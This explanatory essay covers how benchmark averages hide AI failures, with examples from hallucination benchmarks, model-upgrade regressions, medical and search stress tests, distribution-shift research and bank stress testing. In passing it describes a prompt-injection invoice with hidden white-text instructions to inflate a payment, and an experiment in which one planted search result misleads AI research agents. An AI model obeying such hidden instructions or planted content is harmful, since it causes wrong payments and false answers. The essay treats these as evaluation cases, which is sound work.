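# Stress tests of individual AI systems and what benchmark averages miss

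## What a benchmark average reports and what it leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Published results usually give each system a single number, most often a mean, such as 90% of tasks correct for one system and 87% for another. A stress test puts one system under deliberately adverse conditions to find out whether, how and how badly it fails.

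A system can do well on a benchmark and badly in a stress test. We need evidence to know how often this happens, but the reason it can happen is mostly arithmetic. Explaining it requires a few terms.

### The terms

In an invented example, a company uses an AI system to read its suppliers' invoices and enter the amounts due into its payment software. Before switching the system on, the company tested it on 1,000 old invoices for which it already had the right amounts, and gave one point for each correct entry. The invoices and the scoring rule together are a benchmark. Each question or task in a benchmark is an item, here one invoice. An aggregate score is one number, usually a mean, that summarises the results over all the items, such as 97.5% of the amounts correct.

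A system is a model together with its instructions, tools, data and safeguards, as people use it. The company's system consists of a language model, its written instructions, the scanning software, a service that supplies exchange rates, and a rule that a clerk approves any payment above $10,000. Many published benchmarks score only a model in the tester's own set-up, so the score applies to the company's system to the extent that the two set-ups are alike.

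An adverse condition is any circumstance harder than ordinary use, such as an exchange-rate service that stops responding halfway through a batch. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was built or tested on and those it receives in use. For example, the company might take on German suppliers, who write 1.250,00 where its old suppliers wrote 1,250.00. An adversarial input is one chosen to make the system fail, such as an invoice with an instruction in white text on white paper to enter ten times the amount. A failure mode is a distinct way of failing that recurs under identifiable conditions, such as misreading every amount written with a decimal comma, so that 1.250,00 becomes 1.25.

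### The mean as a weighted sum

Sort the items of a benchmark into groups. Write w for a group's share of all the items and a for the system's accuracy on that group. The overall accuracy A is then

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

with the shares adding up to 1. Suppose 95% of the company's invoices are printed and 5% are handwritten, and the system gets 99.5% of the printed ones right but only 59.5% of the handwritten ones:

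0.95 × 99.5% + 0.05 × 59.5% = 94.525% + 2.975% = 97.5%

Handwritten invoices make up 5% of the total, but the system misreads 40% of them, and they account for about 81% of its errors. Another system that read 97.5% of handwritten invoices and 97.5% of the others correctly would get the same score.

If a system's average accuracy is A, its accuracy on a group that makes up a fraction w of the items is lowest when it gets every other item right. The group's accuracy is then (A − (1 − w)) / w. With an average of 97.5%, accuracy could be as low as 50% on a group with 5% of the items, and zero on a group with 2.5%. In general, a system with average A could fail every item in a group whose share of the benchmark is no larger than 1 − A.

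A rise in the average from one version to the next can also hide a decline on some inputs. Suppose an update raises accuracy on printed invoices from 99.5% to 99.9% and lowers it on handwritten ones from 59.5% to 54.5%. The average rises to 97.63%, but suppliers who write their invoices by hand are worse off.

The average depends on the shares as much as on the accuracies, and the builder of the benchmark sets the shares. If the company buys a smaller firm and handwritten invoices grow to 30% of the total, the same system with the same two accuracies gets 87.5% of invoices right.

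Something similar happens with composite scores, which average over whole benchmarks. A widely quoted one is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general tasks each get a quarter of the weight. At the end of September, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A month later the firm released a new version with two new benchmarks and three upgraded ones. On that version Argon scored 50, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and Astra scored 57, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). This seven-point gap could have opened without any change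 to either model.

### What drops out of the sum

Most obviously, a benchmark average leaves out which inputs a system fails on. Ryan Burnell, a Cambridge researcher who led a 2023 paper in *Science* on how researchers report AI evaluations, told VentureBeat that averaging can hide safety problems "because we can't tell where a system is failing". The article's examples include commercial face-recognition systems that had very high overall accuracy but did poorly on darker-skinned faces, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which placed the model in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam but gave no details of the questions it got wrong. A lawyer would want those details before relying on the model. Burnell and his co-authors recommend publishing results item by item and breaking them down by features of the problem. This recovers much of the missing information, but a breakdown can only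 show failures in groups that somebody has thought of and labelled.

A mean also doesn't show whether the same inputs fail each time. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on another. An accuracy of 90% might come from a system that always fails on the same tenth of the items, or from one that fails on every item one time in ten. If each supplier sends the company one invoice a month, the first system makes no errors all year for nine suppliers in ten. With the second, if errors are independent, only about 28% of suppliers (0.9 to the twelfth power) get through the year without one. Testers can tell the two systems apart by running each item repeatedly, but only if they keep the results for each item separate. In one of the index's benchmarks, a set of 100 tasks on long professional documents, Artificial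 Analysis runs every task five times. Its headline score is the share of all 500 attempts that met every criterion, which doesn't distinguish the two cases.

A condition that is absent from the benchmark has zero weight in the weighted sum, so accuracy under it does not affect the total, and adding more items of the kinds already included does not help. The Intelligence Index consists mainly of English text. When the connection to a model fails during testing, the firm retries up to 30 times, and it withholds results affected by persistent connection failures. This is right for comparing models, because the model does not cause the connection failures. But a business that depends on the connection has to deal with outages, and the score does not measure how well its system would handle them.

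A system that can do hard tasks may still fail at easy ones. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), an account of a workshop on AI measurement, gives the example of a model that can solve a complex differential equation but may also answer that 2.11 is greater than 2.9. Angelina Wang of Cornell University, one of the organisers, said that benchmarks test specific tasks and knowledge well, but not the underlying traits that would justify inferring success on easy tasks from success on hard ones. VentureBeat's article has a related example from image recognition, where a model may detect objects by their backgrounds or by watermarks. Such a model scores well as long as the test photographs share those backgrounds.

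Last, a plain count of right and wrong answers doesn't measure how bad a failure is. Entering an invoice one cent too high loses one point, and so does entering it a thousand times too high. Some benchmarks include severity in the scoring rule. In AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows within the Intelligence Index, a model that breaks a guardrail (something that was in order at the start and had to stay so) gets zero for the whole task, however much of the work it finished. This improves on counting finished work alone, but a model that did damage still gets the same score as one that did nothing.

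### Guessing and abstaining on AA-Omniscience

The clearest current example is what models do when they do not know an answer. An ordinary accuracy score gives no points for either a wrong answer or an admission of not knowing, so guessing can only raise a model's score. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its AA-Omniscience benchmark, it argued that this grading gives models, and the laboratories training them, an incentive to attempt every question.

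The current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Another AI model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The benchmark reports three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among all those graded incorrect, partial or not attempted. The net score ranges from −100 to 100, adding points for correct answers, subtracting points for incorrect ones and giving zero for questions not attempted.

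The table below gives figures for three leading models in late October 2026. The last two columns and the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are approximate because they are calculated from the published rates and net scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers out of 3,000 | Wrong share of answers graded right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 46 | 60 | 4% |
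| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 54 | 140 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 48 | 520 | 21% |

GPT-6 Astra, like Opus, had a hallucination rate of 50%. Opus was the most accurate of the three, but it also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. When it answered, it was wrong about one time in five. People who can check every answer might well prefer Opus, but it is probably the wrong choice for anyone who will act on its answers unchecked.

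The Intelligence Index barely reflects this, with Carbon at 59 and Opus at 58. Hallucination rate carries 5% of the index's weight, so the 39-point gap between the two models moves the total by just under 2 points. Opus's lead in accuracy, which carries 10%, offsets about 0.7 of that. A buyer looking only at the index would have seen two nearly identical models. A Tom's Hardware headline called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Argon had a lower hallucination rate, so the claim is at most true of Carbon's net score.

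The split between knowledge and guessing had already appeared in April, when Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led every other model on accuracy, at 57%, but had a hallucination rate of 86%, against 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall in the rate from 92% to 51%, with only a modest gain in accuracy. Evidently, a large change in behaviour can barely change the accuracy figure. Both results are from the older version of the test, so they are not directly comparable with the table.

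The rankings also change quickly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that by mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra had overtaken both Carbon and Opus 5.5 on the index, and that only Claude Fable 5.2 had higher AA-Omniscience accuracy.

None of these rates predicts how often a model will mislead a user in ordinary work. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, ran each question once, and gave the models no tools, whereas a system with a search engine might guess far less. The rates also depend on definitions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% within hours of publication. The gap between that 2% and the 50% above doesn't show that either figure is dishonest, because a rate taken over all responses to everyday questions would be far below one taken over the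 failures on a hard quiz. The hallucination rate is also still a mean, so a hospital can't tell from it whether the guesses fall on questions about drug doses.

### What averages are good for

Benchmark averages remain in use partly because they make systems easy to compare. When Artificial Analysis launched the new AA-Omniscience in October, it could compare 86 models on the same test, and a reader can take in the result at a glance. Such comparisons need common tasks and conditions, which a stress test built around one company's system does not supply. Averages can also be quite stable, even though they leave information out. Across those 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed on average by 0.2 points.

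Averages are also the natural way to track progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, finds that the best models' scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. Stanford HAI's annual AI Index report (2026) records a gain of 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written to be hard for AI. Either trend would be difficult to identify from individual failure reports. However, the AI Index also finds that models now reach the ceiling within months on tests meant to stay challenging for years, and the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) warns that scores from different versions of an index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

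Raschka uses the Intelligence Index as a broad check on a new release, and an average seems useful for a single system in the same way, as a minimum check that it works. If the invoice reader gets only 70% of ordinary invoices right, the company can send it back without testing it under adverse conditions. A high average is also informative. By the earlier formula, an overall accuracy of 97.5% means that accuracy on any group making up half of the items is at least 95%. This minimum is lower for smaller groups, and it holds only for inputs in the mix that the benchmark used.

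## Evidence that stress tests find failures which averages hide

A benchmark average can hide failures, and to learn how common they are, researchers have to test the same systems under ordinary and adverse conditions and compare the results. If ordinary scores predict stressed scores well, the stress test adds little beyond a lower number. The average has hidden a difference if systems with equal ordinary scores perform differently under stress, or if a lower-scoring system overtakes a higher-scoring one.

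In experiments, systems with similar ordinary scores tend to perform differently on stress tests, and systems can lose most of their accuracy when testers design the conditions to mislead them. The ordinary average is often a good guide to stress-test results when the changes are milder, and when the systems being compared differ a lot in ability.

### Gains and losses that cancel

Averages can hide a lot even without a stress test. Companies that build on a commercial model have to switch to a newer one when the vendor retires it, and they usually judge the switch by benchmark scores. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how such switches affect performance on individual items. They asked three successive OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) each of 900 questions 50 times. The questions came from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge, 500 items), the hard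 part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics, 100 items) and IFBench (following exact instructions about the output, 300 items).

Each model answers every item 50 times, so each item has its own accuracy before and after the upgrade. Xu and Wu count an item as reliably worse only if its accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points, for instance from 45 right answers in 50 to 35, and the drop is statistically significant under Fisher's exact test. This test gives the probability of seeing a difference this large if both models had the same chance of answering correctly. Hundreds of such tests will produce some small probabilities by luck, so Xu and Wu tighten the significance threshold to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items at 5% or less. They count an item as reliably better if it meets the same criteria in the other direction. An item is practically equivalent if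 the 95% confidence interval for its change stays within 20 points either way, and the rest are inconclusive.

Xu and Wu ran a permutation check to see how often this procedure produces false positives. For each item, they pooled the 100 answers from the two models, split them at random into two groups of 50, and repeated the whole classification. Because the groups no longer correspond to models, any "reliable" change between them is spurious. They did this 1,000 times for each comparison, and in at least 95% of the repetitions the procedure flagged no items at all. Chance variation in sampling is therefore unlikely to explain the changes in the table.

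| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
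| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

In every comparison, some items got better and others got worse. Among the comparisons where the average rose, IFBench had the largest share of worsened items, at 8.3% (25 of 300 prompts). Accuracy can also fall across a whole subject, as it did on SuperGPQA's 57 medicine questions, where it dropped 3.2 points while the overall score rose 2.3 points.

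Some failures have superficial causes. Formatting accounts for almost all of the later fall on IFBench. When the scorer tolerated surface differences in format, the drop shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04. The full drop would still affect a company whose software reads the output automatically, though staff reading the same output might not notice it.

Running each item once would have missed most of the reliable declines. Across all nine comparisons (the table leaves out the direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol), 202 items reliably worsened. When Xu and Wu drew one answer per model at random, only 87 of those 202 went from right to wrong. Another 88 items went from right to wrong but had not reliably worsened.

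These percentages don't carry over to other workloads, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks on which the models still give mixed answers. On MMLU-Pro, an older knowledge test, only 2 of 30 sampled items met that criterion, so an upgrade would probably change far fewer answers there. The study also covers only one vendor. But gains and losses can also cancel in an average taken under stress, so a tester who reports only "82% correct with faulty tools" omits much of what the test found.

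### Ordinary scores that do not survive stress

Adverse conditions can have far larger effects. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four small imitation internets, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites about laws, companies and people that do not exist. For each question, a model can use a search tool and an article-reading tool for up to 100 rounds. Because the worlds are invented, the model can't rely on memory. Shah and Ozgur also dropped every question that GPT-5 answered correctly without tools in at least two of four tries.

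In the adverse condition, one false article appears at the top of the first page of search results, and everything else stays the same. One question is about the maximum fine under an invented law for deploying an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets. At least four independent articles give the correct figure, $2.5 million. The planted article gives $8.7 million, cites a made-up study, and calls the correct figure a common mistake.

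Six models each answered 587 questions ten times without a planted article and ten times with it. With the article, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%, o1's from 39.0% to 8.4% and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%. Two small models scored close to zero in both conditions. GPT-5 hardly searched more when the article was present, making 6.6 tool calls per question compared with 6.5, and the models' stated confidence stayed high. People using the same search tool on 50 of the questions got 98% right without the article and 93% with it, so the questions were still answerable.

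The models' ranking did not change, so a buyer who had seen only the ordinary scores would still have picked the best of the six, but would have badly misjudged whether it could be left to do research unsupervised. The ordinary scores also overstated the differences between models. GPT-5's lead over o3, for example, shrank from 16.7 points to 1.5.

The 18.2% is accuracy under attack, because every stressed run included a planted article. If attacks are rare, accuracy in ordinary use is much higher. All six models come from OpenAI, and GPT-5 has had several successors, so the result may not hold for other companies' models or newer ones. Shah and Ozgur did not try placing the false article lower in the results, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from its position and how much from its content. They gave every model the same short prompt, which asked it to be sceptical and compare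 sources. A system that refuses to answer until two sources agree might do much better.

The models in that study had different ordinary scores to begin with. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, come closer to comparing models with equal ordinary scores. Clinicians wrote pairs of medical cases, one clean and one stressed, with 40 pairs for each of six kinds of stress. Some stressed versions bury the symptoms in irrelevant detail, some use a patient's everyday language, and some have the patient contradict the laboratory results. On the clean version of one task, picking out the most urgent complaint, five of the seven models got 39 of 40 cases right (97.5%). But when the models had to extract facts from noisy patient stories, their scores on what the paper calls the metabolic index ranged from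 0.64 to 4.98. Shen and colleagues present this 7.8-fold spread as a safety risk that accuracy misses.

It is worth asking how much of the spread the index itself creates. They define it as

metabolic index = (recall × purity) / log₁₀(tokens + 1)

Recall is the share of the facts in the answer key that the model found, purity is the share of the model's stated facts that are in the key, and tokens are the word pieces in its answer. The index penalises length, so a perfect answer of 100 tokens scores 0.50 and a perfect answer of 1,000 tokens scores 0.33, although both are equally safe.

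A worse problem is that four of the seven models have reported averages above 4, which the formula doesn't allow. Recall and purity can't exceed 1, so the highest possible score, for a perfect answer one token long, is about 3.3. Either the published formula is incomplete or the scores are on some other scale. In both cases, a reader can't work out what makes up the gap between two models' scores.

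The index also separated models before any stress. All seven had a clean recall between 92.5% and 95%, but by the published figures GPT-5's clean index was about 5.1 and a compressed Qwen model's was 2.67. The 97.5% and the 7.8-fold spread come from different tasks, and the model with the lowest index was not one of the five that tied. Four of those five had stressed scores between 4.01 and 4.98, while the compressed Qwen model scored 1.06.

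Shen and colleagues also report the number of right and wrong answers for two of the tasks. The table below is based on those counts, and each entry is out of 40 cases.

| Model | Urgency, clean | Urgency, everyday language | Contradiction, clean | Contradiction, stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 | 38 | 33 | 29 |
| DeepSeek | 39 | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 38 | 39 | 35 |
| Qwen3-Max | 39 | 38 | 40 | 34 |
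| Qwen3-32B, compressed | 39 | 39 | 38 | 37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 31 | 33 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B, medically fine-tuned | 34 | 24 to 30 | 28 | 20 |

Everyday language barely affected the five tied models, but Qwen3-8B went from one case behind them on clean input to at least seven behind under stress. This result is small, but it is the study's clearest support for its main claim because the task and scoring are the same for both kinds of input.

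Stress changed the ranking of the stronger models on the contradiction task. Qwen3-Max fell from 40 out of 40 to 34, while DeepSeek rose from 34 to 38. But the models already differed on the clean version, and with 40 cases each, gaps of a few cases could be luck. So the counts suggest that stress can separate models that look alike, but by much less than 7.8-fold.

Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft had found similar reversals a year earlier, using ordinary accuracy. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), they removed the images from multiple-choice questions that pair a short case history with a medical image. On 1,141 questions from the journal *JAMA*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 both scored 84.8% with images. Without them, Gemini scored 74.9% and o3 82.7%.

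In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image so that a different option became correct. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 71.7% to 37.5%, while the older GPT-4o rose from 36.7% to 41.7%, so o4-mini went from 35 points ahead to 4 points behind. The test had only 40 questions, and the researchers acknowledge that the new images may simply have been harder to read.

Higher accuracy is not always better in tests like these. Gu and colleagues selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Random guessing among the five options would score 20%. Without the images, GPT-5 still chose the right option 37.7% of the time. GPT-4o scored 3.4%, mostly because it declined to answer, which is what a hospital would want if an image failed to load.

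GPT-5's result also suggests that part of its ordinary score came from cues in the text, or from having seen the questions in training. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) examines these two explanations for text-only tests in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Earlier language models kept much of their accuracy on such tests even after researchers deleted all the nouns or shuffled the words. The paper repeats the experiments with eight large language models, checks them on 368 newly written items, and attributes the retained accuracy to shortcuts in the datasets rather than to memorised answers. Passing this kind of stress test is therefore not necessarily a sign of strength in a model.

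Some of the Microsoft tests found little. Shuffling the answer options with the image present raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 70.9%. Shuffling them with the image missing lowered it from 37.7% to 32.0%, or by ten questions. Gu and colleagues also report that newer models generally kept an advantage over older ones under stress, although the gains were modest.

### Why equal scores come apart

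D'Amour, Heller and colleagues offered an explanation for these divergences before today's chatbots existed, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Developers usually check a trained model on held-out data, which are examples set aside from the same source as the training data. The researchers call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 is solved by 5 and 5, but also by 9 and 1. A second equation could rule out one of these solutions. Similarly, a stress test can distinguish between models that have the same held-out score.

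D'Amour and colleagues showed that two models trained in the same way often fail in different ways. That finding differs from a more familiar problem, in which the training data contain a misleading pattern that every good model will learn. In one example of this problem that they cite, a skin-cancer model relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Such patterns alone can't explain why the failures differ, because both models should learn them and fail in the same way.

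Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict how well it would do on pixelated ones compared with the other copies.

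Tests with more practical stakes gave similar but weaker results. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions varied in accuracy on particular skin types, although for most skin types chance could account for the variation. One hundred language models trained to work out whom a pronoun refers to all had accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%, but some relied much more than others on gender stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between a model's behaviour and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

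A stress test's result applies to the particular trained model that was tested, and retraining it with the same data and code may produce a model that fails elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues worked with models trained for one task, and nobody outside the large laboratories can afford to train a leading language model 50 times to repeat the experiment. But their explanation is that many different models fit the same data equally well, and that does not obviously stop being true as models grow.

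### When accuracy carries over to new conditions

A year later, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. The team trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on data like the training data (in distribution) against its accuracy after a distribution shift (out of distribution). For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line.

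On a newly collected version of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the line relating ordinary accuracy to shifted accuracy accounted for 99.6% of the variation in shifted accuracy across 219 models. The figure was 98.4% for satellite images, where the shifted test used later years and scored each model on its worst region of the world. Shifted scores were often clearly lower than ordinary ones, but the line predicted the size of the drop. Training a model for longer, or on more data from the same source, changed both scores but kept the model on the line.

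The lines are straight only after a change of scale. Miller and colleagues apply the probit function, written Φ⁻¹, which turns an accuracy into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. They also give a simple model in which a line should appear. Imagine two classes of data points, each forming a round cloud in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α, multiplies their spread by γ, and also pushes them in a random direction. For classifiers that divide the space with a flat boundary,

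Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

With α/γ = 0.7, for instance, a classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy would fall to about 82%, and one with 95% to about 88%. The approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows, because a random direction is then almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one direction that affects the classifier's output, so a random push has little effect.

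This argument depends on the push being random. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose a direction that lowers the accuracy of one of them, so two classifiers with the same ordinary accuracy can differ greatly in accuracy on the pushed inputs. Miller and colleagues point this out, and their result gives little reassurance about adversarial inputs.

They also found exceptions that involved no adversary. In the clearest one, models were tested on slides of breast tissue from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on these slides. A second exception was plain random noise added to small photographs, where ordinary accuracy accounted for only 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy images. When the researchers gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs, the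 figure rose to 93%, as their theory predicts.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reported more exceptions. On some real datasets, models with better ordinary accuracy did worse after the data shifted. A developer who keeps only the model with the best ordinary score on such a dataset will discard the most robust one, and researchers who select models for a study this way can't discover the problem.

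*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) finds that such reversals can happen when some training labels are wrong and the data also contain a spurious feature, one that correlates with the right answer in training but less so elsewhere. In the experiments, the relationship stayed positive with a little label noise but turned negative with more. It also stayed positive when training stopped before the models had fitted every wrong label.

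Much of the apparent conflict with D'Amour and colleagues comes from the range of models compared. Miller and colleagues' models ran from weak to excellent, whereas D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50 had almost identical ordinary scores, and a gap of a tenth of a point between copies did not predict which would do better under stress. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image model, BiT, which scored 86.2% on ordinary images against ResNet-50's 75.9%. BiT was also ahead under every stress they report for both models, with 55.5% against 19.7% on pixelated images and 52.0% against 25.9% on photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings.

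### When an average predicts stressed performance

Many buyers' choices fall between those extremes, with candidates a few points apart. Tests that reword questions without changing their meaning are relevant to these choices. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typing errors, stray spaces, irrelevant personas and paraphrases to popular benchmarks. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful change to spelling or spacing lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3% for GPT-5. Paraphrasing lowered it by 0.4% for Claude and 5.7% for GPT-5. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

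Those figures probably overstate the everyday effect. The drops are for the worst change in each category, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Each model also answered each version only once, so some of the measured sensitivity to wording is randomness, the kind Xu and Wu removed by asking 50 times. The finding about rankings does have some independent support. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports that replacing words with synonyms on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, moved GPT-4.1 Nano from eighth place to twelfth.

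The strongest recent case for relying on averages is an IBM paper, *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave nine open models 100 examples from each of six datasets, each in 24 versions that differed in wording, worked examples, added noise or sampling settings. They counted a model as robust on an example only if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions. Across the combinations of model and dataset, average performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

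Models with high scores will be somewhat consistent anyway, but these models were much more consistent than their scores alone would explain. On film reviews, where all the models scored between 95% and 97%, they were consistent on 81% to 94% of examples. If they had made errors at the same rate but independently, the range would have been 33% to 54%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models become robust on a task once they master it, and that researchers may not need to put so much effort into measuring robustness separately.

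This is good evidence about tasks but weaker evidence about the choice between two models. The six datasets range from film reviews to graduate-level science, and models answer easy questions consistently and hard ones inconsistently, which explains much of the 92.4%. On a single dataset, models with similar averages can still differ a lot in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two sizes of the same OpenAI open model scored within one point of each other, but the larger was consistent on 78% of examples and the smaller on 56%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues leave out commercial models, adversarial attacks and tool use, and they warn against extending their conclusion to such cases.

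An average is therefore most useful for predicting performance under stress when the systems' scores are far apart, as those of ResNet-50 and BiT were, or when the task is easy for all of them and the change in conditions is slight. It also helps if the change preserves the cues the systems rely on. An average predicts poorly when the scores are nearly tied, when the new conditions remove a shortcut, or when somebody is trying to cause a failure. Even in a favourable case, it mainly predicts which system will do better. To predict how far accuracy will fall, somebody has to run a range of systems under both conditions and measure the line that relates their scores.

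The company with the invoice reader could try this for its new German suppliers. It would run many candidate systems on its old invoices and on a sample of German ones, convert the accuracies with the probit function, and plot each system's German result against its old one. If the points fell on a line, the company could estimate the next candidate's accuracy on German invoices from its accuracy on the old ones. Three or four candidates would be too few to rule out a line that appeared by chance (the smallest set behind Miller and colleagues' lines had 39 models), so most buyers would find it cheaper to test the German invoices directly. The line also wouldn't predict how a system handles the invoice with hidden instructions in white text, because the sender can keep rewriting the instructions until they work.

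## How banks test one borrower, a loan portfolio and a whole bank

The company tests its invoice reader on German invoices before taking on German suppliers, much as a bank checks whether a borrower could still repay a loan in a recession. US bank supervisors' handbooks have described stress testing since at least 1998. Banks also link the test of one borrower to the risk to the whole bank.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises US national banks. Its 2012 guidance for banks with up to $10 billion in assets, *Community Bank Stress Testing*, describes four kinds of test. Most start from a scenario, which specifies a set of adverse conditions and how severe they are.

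- A transaction test, or borrower-level test, estimates whether one borrower could still pay under the scenario.
- A portfolio-level test estimates the total loss over many loans under one shared scenario.
- An enterprise test adds the bank's other risks, such as a rise in interest rates or a shortage of cash, and works out their combined effect.
- A reverse stress test starts from an unacceptable outcome and works back to the conditions that would cause it.

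### One borrower

The usual measure of a property owner's ability to pay is the debt-service coverage ratio. The OCC's handbook on commercial real estate lending defines it as

coverage = yearly net operating income / yearly debt payments

For example, the owner of an office building might earn $1.5 million a year after running costs and owe the bank $1.0 million a year in interest and repayments, which gives a coverage ratio of 1.5. In the bank's scenario, tenants leave and income falls by 25%, to $1.125 million, while a higher interest rate raises the payments to $1.2 million. Coverage falls to 1.125 / 1.2, or 0.94, and the owner is $75,000 a year short.

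Neither change alone would have done this. Coverage would have been 1.13 with only the loss of income and 1.25 with only the higher payments, so a bank that tested them separately would have concluded that the loan was safe.

A loan with coverage below 1 can still be repaid from the owner's savings or by a guarantor, and the OCC's handbook tells lenders to look at both. The handbook sets no single safe level of coverage. A lower ratio can be enough for a building with long leases to reliable tenants, while a hotel may need a higher one because its income fluctuates.

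Now suppose the bank has ten such borrowers, each owing $1.0 million a year, and applies the same scenario to all of them.

| Borrower | Ordinary coverage | Stressed coverage | Yearly surplus or shortfall under stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.20 | 2.00 | +$1,200,000 |
| B | 2.88 | 1.80 | +$960,000 |
| C | 2.40 | 1.50 | +$600,000 |
| D | 2.00 | 1.25 | +$300,000 |
| E | 1.76 | 1.10 | +$120,000 |
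| F | 1.68 | 1.05 | +$60,000 |
| G | 1.50 | 0.94 | −$75,000 |
| H | 1.44 | 0.90 | −$120,000 |
| I | 1.36 | 0.85 | −$180,000 |
| J | 1.28 | 0.80 | −$240,000 |
| Average | 1.95 | 1.22 | +$262,500 |

Four of the ten borrowers can't pay under stress, even though average stressed coverage is 1.22. Together, those four are $615,000 a year short. The other six have $3.24 million to spare, but the bank has no right to use A's surplus to pay J's debt.

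The scenario in the table multiplies every ratio by 0.625, so the borrowers stay in the same order. The bank could have identified the four that fail from their ordinary coverage, since any borrower below 1.6 fails. Miller and colleagues' straight lines similarly allow a model's accuracy on shifted data to be predicted from its ordinary accuracy.

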